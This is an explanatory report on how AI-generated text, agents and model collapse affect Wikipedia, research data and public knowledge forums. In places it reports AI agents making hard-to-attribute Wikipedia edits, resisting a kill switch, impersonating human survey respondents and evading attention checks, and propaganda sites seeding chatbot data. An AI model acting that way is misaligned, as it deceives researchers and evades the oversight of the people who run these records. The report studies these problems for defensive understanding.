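OpenAI said it appreciated the "detailed findings" and was working with the foundation to analyse the activity, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). Two days after the statement, OpenAI disputed part of the account. *OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов са сбоем в Wikimedia* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, quotes the company as saying that its investigation had not so far established any effect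 on the service in May.

The foundation's findings include no false statements in articles, so they are better evidence of how hard such activity is to trace than of pollution of the encyclopedia. Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's chief product and technology officer, said she was concerned about the effort it took to investigate and attribute the edits (Muncaster, 2026, *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*). The foundation also warned that agents might make misleading edits at scale (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). Volunteers and its security staff would then have to find and undo them.

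### From faster deletion to a ban

Editors on English Wikipedia normally delete an article only after a seven-day discussion, but they can delete clear cases such as vandalism and advertising faster. In August 2025 they extended the faster procedure to AI text that nobody had reviewed. heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains that an article qualifies if it contains phrases that a chatbot addresses to its user, such as "Here is your article about…". Such a phrase suggests that the person who submitted the article hadn't read it. An article also qualifies if its citations are fabricated or irrelevant. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives the example of beetle research cited in an article on computer science.

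These tests should rarely catch a careful human writer, but they also miss most of the articles Wiki Education flagged. Only 7% of those had invented sources. The rest cited real and relevant ones, so an administrator had no grounds for fast deletion unless a chatbot phrase remained in the text.

By December 2025 the English edition also had a short guideline against using LLMs to generate new articles "from scratch", but editors could still add AI text to existing ones. In March 2026 editors banned LLM-generated text in both new and existing articles. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the ban.

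*Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (Boing Boing, 2026) describes two exceptions to the ban. Editors may ask an LLM for basic copyedits to their own writing and accept some of them after review, provided the LLM adds no content of its own. They may also use an LLM to translate a whole article, which could introduce the kind of translation errors that OKA is trying to prevent.

Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the ban, worried about agents as well as people. Earlier that month, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others. Lebleu told Adair that an agent can run all day and cause disruption on a much larger scale than a human editor, even one using an LLM. David Lovett, a veteran editor, liked the spirit of the rule but thought it wasn't strict enough.

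Another measure is Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content. If an editor has an established history of AI use, others can assume that a series of that editor's contributions breaks the rules and revert them without review. They can also propose a page for deletion if that editor is its only significant contributor. Any editor can reverse a removal.

This greatly reduces the work of removing bad text. Wiki Education's staff needed a month to check 178 articles, and volunteers couldn't do the same for every prolific chatbot user. But some accurate, properly sourced sentences will disappear along with the bad ones.

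### Have these measures worked?

The clearest results come from Wiki Education, which tested training and monitoring rather than Wikipedia's rules. In the second half of 2025, it taught participants not to paste in chatbot text and ran their edits through Pangram almost in real time. It automatically emailed participants whose text was flagged, and staff reverted AI text that reached live articles.

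Based on earlier trends, Wiki Education would have expected about 25% of participants to add AI-generated text to articles, but only 5% did. Most of the 1,406 alerts came from early exercises, and only 314 concerned live articles. Only 3% of the 6,357 new editors had more than one alert, which suggests that a first warning deterred many of them.

The difference between 25% and 5% is large, but the 25% is a projection and there was no comparison group. The same detector, Pangram, prompted the warnings and measured the result. Some participants may have reworded AI text until Pangram stopped flagging it, which would lower the count without making the text match its sources. Most newcomers to Wikipedia also have no instructor or paid staff watching their edits. The experiment shows that close supervision probably helps, but it ended before the March 2026 ban, so it didn't measure the ban's effect.

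Stricter rules also make false accusations more harmful. WikiProject AI Cleanup's guide, written by Wikipedia volunteers to help each other find AI text, warns editors not to trust their own impressions too much, because even heavy users of LLMs judge correctly only about 90% of the time. At that accuracy, most accusations can be wrong if AI articles are rare. Suppose AI wrote 50 out of 1,000 new articles, and an editor who is right 90% of the time about both kinds judges them all. The editor would correctly flag 45 AI articles but wrongly flag 95 human ones, so about two-thirds of the accusations would be false. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would wrongly flag only about 10 human articles. Editors who look only at articles that already seem suspicious should do better than the editor in this example.

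Many of Wiki Education's students swore that they had written the text that the AI detector Pangram flagged. Some flags were wrong because Pangram had trouble with bibliographies and outlines, so Wiki Education stopped sending emails about those exercises. Other participants said they had only used the writing assistant Grammarly to copyedit. Wiki Education found that Pangram never flagged Grammarly's smallest corrections, but did flag text produced by its more advanced features.

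Wiki Education allowed text back into Wikipedia if the instructor could confirm that the information was accurate and find it in the cited sources, which largely avoided arguments over who had written it. Many instructors who tried this concluded that the text couldn't be verified. This test is fairer than a detector score because it gives an honest student a way to clear their work, but somebody has to read the sources.

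The operator of an AI agent that Wikipedia had blocked made a different complaint. Editors had correctly identified the account as an AI agent, but in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned*, he calls the ban an "overreaction" and objects to their attempts to stop the agent with a kill switch and find out who ran it.

### Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI

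Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025. In contrast to Wikipedia's ban, it has AI write its articles. Saeedeh Mohammadi and Taha Yasseri of Trinity College Dublin carried out a large-scale comparison of the two encyclopedias and found that many Grokipedia articles closely resembled their Wikipedia counterparts, but a substantial subset differed markedly in style, sourcing and political leaning. Yasseri summarises the difference in sourcing in the title of *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study*.

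A difference in political leaning doesn't establish which encyclopedia is more accurate. Finding out would require checking a sample of claims in each against the sources they cite, as Wiki Education did for its flagged articles. Until someone does this, it is unclear whether Grokipedia has the same problem with unsupported claims.

The close resemblance also limits Grokipedia's use as a check on Wikipedia. If an article in one derives from the other, their agreement is not evidence that either is correct, just as a newspaper's use of the name "Brazilian aardvark", copied from Wikipedia, was no evidence that coatis had that name. An error that editors have removed from Wikipedia could survive in Grokipedia and return to Wikipedia if a journalist repeats it and an editor cites the journalist.

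## Do polluted datasets damage later AI models and research?

New AI models have kept improving despite the AI-generated text on the web, though some false claims do get into models and reappear in their answers. The damage to research may be more serious, because AI can now fill in the surveys that social scientists rely on and turn public health data into large numbers of weak papers.

### How a meaningless phrase got into papers and models

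In November 2022 a Russian chemist reported on PubPeer that a paper about breaking down ibuprofen in waste water contained the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique, but there is no vegetative kind. The chemist also told Alexander Magazinov, one of Cabanac's co-authors on *Tortured phrases*, who searched for the phrase and found more papers containing it. When Retraction Watch published *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, Google Scholar listed nearly two dozen.

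Magazinov suspected that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a 1959 article printed in two columns, with "vegetative" in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that reads straight across the page would join them. ZME Science traces the phrase to scanning errors of this kind in two papers from the 1950s.

Translation is another possible origin. In Persian, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and most of the papers Magazinov found had authors from Iran. When the publisher MDPI corrected one of them, it changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy", which is consistent with a mistranslation. Both accounts may be right, since the scanning error explains how the phrase could have entered a training corpus, and mistranslation explains why it kept appearing in place of a real technique.

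The Conversation's *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (2025) calls the phrase a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce. The researchers who wrote it gave several models passages from the old papers to continue. GPT-3 tended to produce the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not, so the phrase probably entered through the much larger collection of web pages that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. This doesn't show that AI wrote the newer papers containing the phrase. The ibuprofen paper came out before ChatGPT, though its authors could have used an earlier model.

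Publishers disagreed about what to do. Springer Nature retracted the ibuprofen paper in 2024 for several reasons, including a compromised peer review. Elsevier defended a paper on bacterial cellulose from the same year, telling Retraction Watch that the phrase was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures".

Cabanac's Problematic Paper Screener, a program that searches 130 million articles every week, now looks for the phrase. This works because the phrase has no legitimate use. The same method would not find a false claim written in ordinary words.

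### How model collapse works

Model collapse is a general loss of accuracy and variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) divides it into two stages. Early on, a model loses the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. Later, its output has little variety and bears little resemblance to the original data.

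The simplest example starts with a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes quantities such as people's heights. Draw M samples from it and calculate their mean and variance (a measure of spread). Then discard the samples, draw M new ones from a bell curve with that mean and variance, and repeat. Each round stands for one generation of AI models.

The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples always lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is slightly too small on average:

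expected variance after n generations = (1 − 1/M)ⁿ × original variance

With 100 samples, each generation loses 1% of the expected variance. After 100 generations, 0.99¹⁰⁰ or about 37% is left.

Statisticians can remove this bias by dividing by M − 1 instead of M, and Shumailov and colleagues' theorem uses this corrected estimate. The expected variance then stays constant, but the variance in any one run still falls to zero with probability 1. Both can be true because the errors multiply. A 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original, so most runs drift downwards, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average constant. With 100 samples, a typical run keeps only about 36% of its variance after 100 generations with the correction, and about 13% without it.

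This example includes only sampling error, which shrinks as the number of samples grows. Shumailov and colleagues name two other sources of error that more data would not remove. A model may be too simple to represent the original distribution, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. The training procedure may also fail to find the best version of the model.

How fast collapse happens depends on the amount of data. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, analysed a model that learns only how often each word occurs. If a word appears λ times in the original text, its chance of surviving k generations is at least

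1 − e^(−λ/k)

A word that appears 100 times is almost certain to survive ten generations and has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 generations. A word that appears once has about a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation. Common words would therefore last a very long time, and Suresh and colleagues conclude that collapse could be very slow with the huge datasets developers use. Their model is far simpler than an LLM, but it suggests that obscure facts would disappear first. According to Kalai and colleagues' argument, LLMs already make the most errors on facts that appear only once in the training corpus.

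### Shumailov's experiment with a language model

To test the idea on text, Shumailov and colleagues further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They measured its performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The extra training reduced perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34.

They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on this artificial dataset, which was as large as the original, and repeated the process for several generations. When they kept none of the original text, the models still learned part of the task, but their perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. Performance fell only slightly when they mixed in a random 10% of the original text at every generation.

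In one example, the models had to continue a passage about the builders of medieval church towers. The first model wrote a muddled but relevant passage on church architecture. The ninth generation's continuation soon turned into a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Over the generations, the models lost variety, producing more of the text that the first model was likely to produce. They also added errors of their own, in text that the first model would almost never have produced. Penalising repetition made the results worse.

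The experiment probably exaggerates how fast this would happen. The models generated text with beam search, a method that looks for the most probable continuation and so leaves out unusual ones. No developer would knowingly throw away all human text and keep the unfiltered output of a small model. There was little damage when 10% of the original text was kept, and this became the main point of dispute.

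### What happens if the original data are kept

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that AI text is added to the human text on the web rather than replacing it. They trained small language models on a collection of simple children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. Performance got steadily worse when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or improved when the stories accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the test shows that keeping the starting data prevents further decline even when that data is AI-generated.

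They also proved the point for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let d be the number of input variables, σ² the variance of the noise, and T the number of data points that each generation adds. After n generations, the expected error on new data is

if data replace: σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1) × n

if data accumulate: σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The first formula, from earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues, grows without limit. The sum in the second never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because the nth batch of data makes up only 1/n of the total. Its noise therefore shifts the fitted line by only 1/n as much, and squaring the error turns this into 1/n².

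Having more data isn't enough by itself. If each generation trains on a larger but purely synthetic dataset, the error grows slowly but still has no limit:

| Generation | Replace | Larger, all synthetic | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

*Expected error as a multiple of the first generation's.*

Although the error is bounded when data accumulates, the model at generation 100 does 63% worse than the first one despite training on 100 times as much data. The same amount of real data would have made it far better. Image models in the same study also slowly got worse as data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared from the faces they generated. However, the proof assumes that nobody adds new human data after the first generation, which is too pessimistic.

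### Can a small share of synthetic data do harm?

Dohmatob and colleagues proved in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), again for simplified models, that even a small, fixed share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving performance. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* likewise describes collapse as "highly sensitive to even minimal synthetic fractions".

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose someone estimates an average from N data points, and a share p of them come from a source that is off by an amount b. Then

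expected squared error ≈ variance ÷ N + (p × b)²

Adding data reduces the first term but not the second. If the variance is 100, b is 10 and 1% of the data are bad, the bad data account for about 1% of the error with 100 data points and 99% with a million. Small experiments could therefore miss an effect that limits large models.

This result is compatible with that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who define collapse as error that grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues use the word for error that stops falling. Gerstgrasser and colleagues warn that researchers use "model collapse" for at least four different things. In the example, the total error with a million data points is about a hundredth of what it was with 100, so the model has improved greatly even though the bad data now limit further improvement.

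Both results also assume that developers use synthetic text without checking it. In practice developers filter it, and some now train on it deliberately. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a "fully synthetic" recipe for LLMs. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies what happens when a verifier, such as a person or a better model, discards bad synthetic examples before each round of training. In linear regression, this can make the next model better than one trained on the real data alone, depending on the amount of synthetic data and the verifier's strictness and bias. Over many rounds, the model moves towards what the verifier accepts, so it eventually picks up any bias the verifier has.

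Verification works best where correctness can be tested independently. A program can test code by running it, and a proof checker can confirm a theorem. To check a claim about history or medicine, a verifier needs reference works and papers, and if these contain the same false claim, the verifier will accept it.

Companies also train their models on text from other companies' models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) found that this can help a model by introducing material its own training data lacked, but can also make different models more alike. If several chatbots then give the same answer, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

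Data selection seems to have more than kept up with pollution so far. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models on a public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025 and compared them on ten sets of mostly multiple-choice questions. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for better model designs. So public training data became much more useful while AI text was spreading across the web. Larger models may depend less on careful selection, and the paper did not test synthetic data.

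### What falling losses show

The best public evidence on the largest models comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token at the end of pretraining, the first stage of its training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. The model gives a probability to each token that actually comes next in a test text, and the loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities.

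*OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives approximate losses of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed internal model. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that these models gave to the correct next token therefore rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, according to a curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

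The acceleration may reflect slow progress in earlier years as much as fast progress in 2026. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that GPT-5.2 barely improved on GPT-4 by this measure, although almost three years separated them. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the drop in 2026 came from solving those problems and applying the accumulated research all at once. The measurement is also in doubt. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

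None of these objections strengthens the case for a general collapse. After the flat years, the losses fell steeply while the web contained more AI text than ever, so either polluted data didn't cause the flat years or OpenAI found a way around the problem. The losses don't rule out less severe damage, because nobody knows how far they would have fallen with cleaner data.

They are also weak evidence about whether models get facts right. OpenAI measured them on its own code, which mostly has to work and which outsiders can't pollute. The choice of code may not matter much for general ability. Ivanov studied how ability relates to loss in open-weight models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, and got similar results with code and web text. But loss on web text rewards a model for predicting what people write, including their mistakes. If most pages repeat a myth, a model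 that expects the myth has a lower loss.

An average also hides rare failures. Suppose one token in a million depends on a particular obscure fact, and pollution cuts the probability a model gives to the correct token from 50% to 0.1%. The model can now barely recall the fact, but its average loss rises by only about 0.000006. Thousands of such facts could disappear in a year without visibly changing OpenAI's curve.

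Finally, the loss describes a model before the second stage of training. Kaplan notes that developers use this stage to teach the model to be honest, among other things. A chatbot's reliability depends on that stage and on whether it can search the web. To find out whether pollution makes chatbots less accurate, someone would have to test successive models on the same obscure facts.

### How much of the web is AI-written?

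The marketing firm Graphite sampled articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models, and ran an AI detector on them. *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (Graphite, 2025) reports that newly published AI articles overtook human ones in late 2024, but that their share had by then stopped growing. AI detectors make errors, and the count excludes forums, reference works and other text that isn't an article.

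The AI-written share of new articles is also a poor measure of what people read or what models learn from. Graphite found that the articles in Google's results were still mostly human-written. Older human text remains online, so AI text makes up a smaller share of the whole web than of new pages, and developers filter what they collect. Training data therefore resembles the accumulating data in Gerstgrasser's study much more than the replaced data in Shumailov's. The share of new articles matters more for subjects with little human text, because a few AI-written pages can make up most of the record.

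### Retracted papers and planted stories in chatbots' answers

A model can learn an error from a paper without learning that the paper was retracted. Thelwall and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, repeatedly asked a small version of GPT-4o to assess the quality of papers that had been retracted or had raised serious concerns. None of the model's reports mentioned a retraction, and it rated many of the papers highly. It also often said that claims from such papers were true when asked. Some of those claims may be true, since journals also retract papers for reasons such as plagiarism. The failure to mention retractions is more worrying, because a retraction is a fact about the paper whether or not its claims are true.

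The training text probably explains much of this. Authors who cite a retracted paper rarely mention the retraction, so the text a model learns from usually presents the paper as sound. A chatbot with a search tool could check whether the paper has been retracted, but only if its developers have made it do so.

People can also plant false stories on purpose. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested leading chatbots on false claims spread by the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian propaganda in bulk. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard concluded that the network was aimed more at AI systems than at human readers, who seldom visit it.

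*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov and colleagues, 2025) found the problem much rarer. The chatbots tested seldom repeated the falsehoods or cited the network, and when they did cite it, the question was usually about something reliable outlets had barely covered. Alyukov and colleagues call such gaps data voids and think they explain the citations better than successful manipulation of the models does.

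The results of the two tests are compatible, because NewsGuard asked about stories the network had promoted, and reputable media have little reason to write about obscure made-up stories. If the chatbot found the story through a search, blocking the site or publishing a good article on the subject can fix the answer at once. But if the story is in the training corpus, it may stay in the model until the developer trains a new one.

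### AI agents that answer surveys

Much research on opinion and behaviour now relies on people paid small amounts to fill in online questionnaires. Researchers use attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular option, to try to exclude careless or automated answers. For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent to test whether these checks still work.

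Westwood gave the agent an invented identity, including an age and a level of education, and the agent stored its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It passed nearly all the attention checks. Westwood also included questions that an LLM can easily answer but most people can't, and the agent answered as if it didn't know. Its written answers matched the education level it had been assigned. When told to favour one side, it changed its answers on politics and still passed the checks.

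A few such answers can change a close result. If 1,000 people in a poll split 51% to 49%, the leader is ahead by 20 people, so 21 fake respondents on the other side would reverse the result while making up about 2% of the sample. In an experiment, fake respondents who ignore the treatment would make a real effect look smaller. A worse problem is that Westwood's agent could guess the researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it.

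Westwood showed what is possible but didn't measure how many respondents in real surveys are AI agents. Respondents have an obvious incentive to use them, though, because an agent can complete a questionnaire for much less than the respondent earns. The resulting errors would also be unusually hard to correct, because later researchers can't find out who produced a row of survey answers, whereas anyone can look up an invented reference years later. Surveys that recruit people by post or interview them in person are less exposed, but they cost far more.

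### Formulaic papers from public health data

An accurate dataset can also lead to a misleading literature. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) combines interviews with physical examinations and laboratory tests, and anyone can download the results. *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak et al., 2025) looked for papers that used NHANES to link a single factor, such as a blood measurement, to a single disease. Journals published only a few of these papers a year until about 2021, but well over a hundred in 2024.

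Testing many pairs of factors and diseases produces false links by chance. With 100 factors and 20 diseases, there are 2,000 pairs to test. If none of the factors had any effect, the usual 5% threshold would still produce about 100 "significant" links, each of which could become a paper. A reader of one of these papers can't tell how many other pairs the researchers tested. Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction for multiple tests to a group of papers on depression, and about half of the reported links were no longer significant. They also found papers that used only some years of the data or some age groups without giving a good reason, which creates more chances to find a link.

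This is the publication bias that Nissen and colleagues modelled, happening much faster. LLMs are a plausible cause, since they can write both the analysis code and the text, and the growth began around the time they became widely available. But the study didn't establish who used them. Paper mills and software that downloads NHANES data automatically could also have contributed, and a template makes such papers easy to produce even without AI.

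The survey data are undamaged, so a careful researcher can rerun any of these analyses. The people harmed are those who rely on the published papers, including anyone who combines them in a review. If many papers report links from the same participants, a reviewer who treats them as independent studies will count the same evidence several times.

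## Is AI reducing the human work that keeps these records accurate?

AI has clearly drawn questions away from Stack Overflow, a large public forum for programmers, and has probably reduced Wikipedia's readership somewhat. It is harder to tell whether people are checking and correcting these records less as a result. Scientific reviewers may be working as hard as ever, but they have more papers to judge and fewer clues to which ones are good.

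Depletion, the loss of human contributions and checking, can make a record less accurate even if nobody adds anything false to it. In the earlier model of a growing record, cutting the correction rate from 2% to 1% a year raises the long-run share of errors from 1.7% to 2.5%, with no change in the supply of new errors.

### Fewer people read Wikipedia

In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% compared with the same months of 2024. According to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*, the foundation discovered the fall after investigating unusually high traffic around May that looked human. It traced this traffic to bots designed to evade detection, updated its detection system, and reclassified the traffic from March to August. If similar bots went unnoticed in 2024, that year's figure is too high and the real fall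 is smaller than 8%.

Marshall Miller, a senior director at the foundation, thinks people increasingly get their information from AI search and social platforms instead. One part of that shift is AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports that a University of Washington paper found they reduced search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%, though Google disputes the measure. Many readers reach Wikipedia without a search engine, so the loss in total page views would be smaller. Chatbots, social media and the foundation's change in counting could all have contributed to the rest of the decline.

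Losing readers can affect Wikipedia's accuracy because editors usually start out as readers. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports the Wikimedia Foundation's warning that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors. But page views are a poor guide to editing. The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked in 2007 and then fell for years, long before chatbots, while the site's audience grew. Some new editors also come through other routes, such as Wiki Education's programmes.

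Comparing subjects on Wikipedia gives better evidence than total activity, because a general decline should affect every subject. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Lyu and others, which found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia in subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute for it.

AI companies also add to the work of running the site. According to Wikimedia slides, bots account for 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. People tend to read popular pages, which are copied to nearby servers. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which more often have to come from the main data centre. Claessens (2026) notes in *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* that AI systems draw heavily on Wikipedia without always sending back readers, contributors or revenue.

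### Questions that programmers no longer ask in public

On Stack Overflow, anyone can post a programming question, and the answers stay online for others to use and correct. A programmer who asks a chatbot may get help faster, but nobody else sees the exchange.

*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, estimated how much ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow. An older decline could also explain a fall in posts, so they compared Stack Overflow with sites that ChatGPT should have affected less: its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then weaker at mathematics. They assumed that, without ChatGPT, posts on Stack Overflow would have changed by the same percentage as posts on the comparison sites. If posts had fallen by 20% on Stack Overflow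 and 5% on the other sites, for example, the relative fall would be 1 − (0.80 ÷ 0.95), or about 16%.

An earlier version of the study estimated that weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16%. The version published in 2024 raised the estimate to 25%, the figure that *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) quotes. Both estimates may be too low, because some users of the comparison sites also had ChatGPT. LLMs replaced Stack Overflow most for programming languages with plenty of training data, which supports the view that AI caused the fall.

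In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed Stack Overflow until 2025. They had an AI model rate the difficulty of 54,600 randomly chosen questions. Basic questions fell from about a third before ChatGPT's release to 6.7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. Basic questions declined mainly in subjects the site already covered well, where LLMs had the most material to learn from. The mix of topics did not shift in a similar way between 2019 and 2022.

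These figures are shares of all questions. The advanced share grew about 3.6-fold, so if the total number of questions fell by more than about 72%, the number of advanced questions fell too.

Losing easy questions may do little harm at first, because Stack Overflow's archive already answers many of them. But software changes, and when old answers stop working, somebody has to post new ones. Chatbots could also get worse, since developers train models on this archive. OpenAI made an agreement with Stack Overflow in 2024 to use its content.

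### Peterson's model: cheap answers leave out rare knowledge

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth looking for. Its model represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people each choose to learn from the whole curve, learn more cheaply from an AI that covers only the middle, or learn nothing. Public knowledge is a curve estimated from the latest 100 things people learned.

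People earn more if their discovery brings public knowledge closer to the truth. Rare knowledge therefore becomes more valuable when others neglect it, but people learn this only gradually, from the results of earlier rounds. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes the current public curve is the whole truth.

Peterson measures the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI cost the same as full learning, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when it was half the price. He calculates that a 20% discount leaves the public 2.3 times as far from the truth as no discount. He gives a ratio of 3.2 for half price, but dividing his distances gives about 4.4.

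Nobody in this model learns anything false, so all the damage comes from omission. The damage is smaller if people quickly notice that rare knowledge is valuable. Without new generations, the public still loses rare ideas, but the loss doesn't keep growing.

The result depends most on how much the AI leaves out. In the main version, the AI omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, which is over 40% of the curve. With a cut-off of two standard deviations, the effect is minimal. Peterson also tested what real models omit by asking two of them to list twenty languages, 100 times each. They named Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although sign languages have slightly more users. Both models were small and from 2023, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

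### Acemoglu's model: people stop learning for themselves

Acemoglu and his co-authors, all at MIT, study how AI affects the effort people put into learning. In their model, good decisions require both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. People who make the effort to learn gain knowledge of their own case and add a little to the community's general knowledge. But they consider only the benefit to their own case, because each person's contribution to general knowledge is tiny. AI advice about their case improves their decisions today but gives them less reason to learn, so they add less to the community's general knowledge.

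The stock needs constant renewal because the world changes. If X is the precision of the community's general knowledge (one divided by the variance of its best estimate), then from one period to the next

1 ÷ new X = 1 ÷ (X + contributions from learning) + amount of change in the world

If X starts at 1, the last term is 0.1 and nobody learns anything, X falls to a half after ten periods and to a third after twenty.

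A smaller stock also makes learning about one's own case less useful, so people reduce their effort further. Whether this becomes a downward spiral depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for learning falls by 1%. When the stock, X, is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, the effort people choose shrinks faster than the effort needed, and a small stock dwindles to nothing, but if ε is below 4, it recovers.

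Acemoglu and colleagues call the disappearance of general knowledge "knowledge collapse". With an elasticity above 4, a community can end up either in collapse or with a high level of general knowledge, depending on where it starts, and sufficiently accurate AI makes collapse certain. With a lower elasticity, general knowledge does not collapse, but more accurate AI still reduces it. In both cases, people are best off in the long run with AI of limited accuracy.

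MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes the policy that follows from this, in which governments would temporarily ban AI agents so that general knowledge could recover, then permanently cap the agents' accuracy. In the model, pooling human knowledge better through public forums, open repositories and search also protects the stock of general knowledge, and always makes people better off. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of pooling knowledge with AI. It finds that systems trained on local or topic-specific data improve learning, and that replacing them with one global system worsens learning about at least one thing.

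*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* objects that nobody has measured the elasticity that the collapse depends on. A value of 4 seems high, since a 10% fall in the reward for learning would then cut effort by about a third. That is hard to imagine in a profession with compulsory training, such as medicine, but easier to imagine for a programmer deciding whether to work out a bug alone.

The critique also rejects the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AI systems already add to it in mathematics, where they produce new proofs that a computer can check. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to include such contributions, and the stock of general knowledge then settles at a low level instead of zero. More accurate AI advice still reduces the stock, but more discovery by AI increases it, so AI that improves at both could leave people with more general knowledge than before.

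Robbins points out in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that people within each generation of the model are identical and that generations don't overlap. Real communities have older members who can pass on what they know. The model also fits Stack Overflow better than Wikipedia, because programmers post questions to solve their own problems and create a public record as a by-product, while Wikipedia's volunteers write mainly for other people.

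### More papers and fewer clues to their quality

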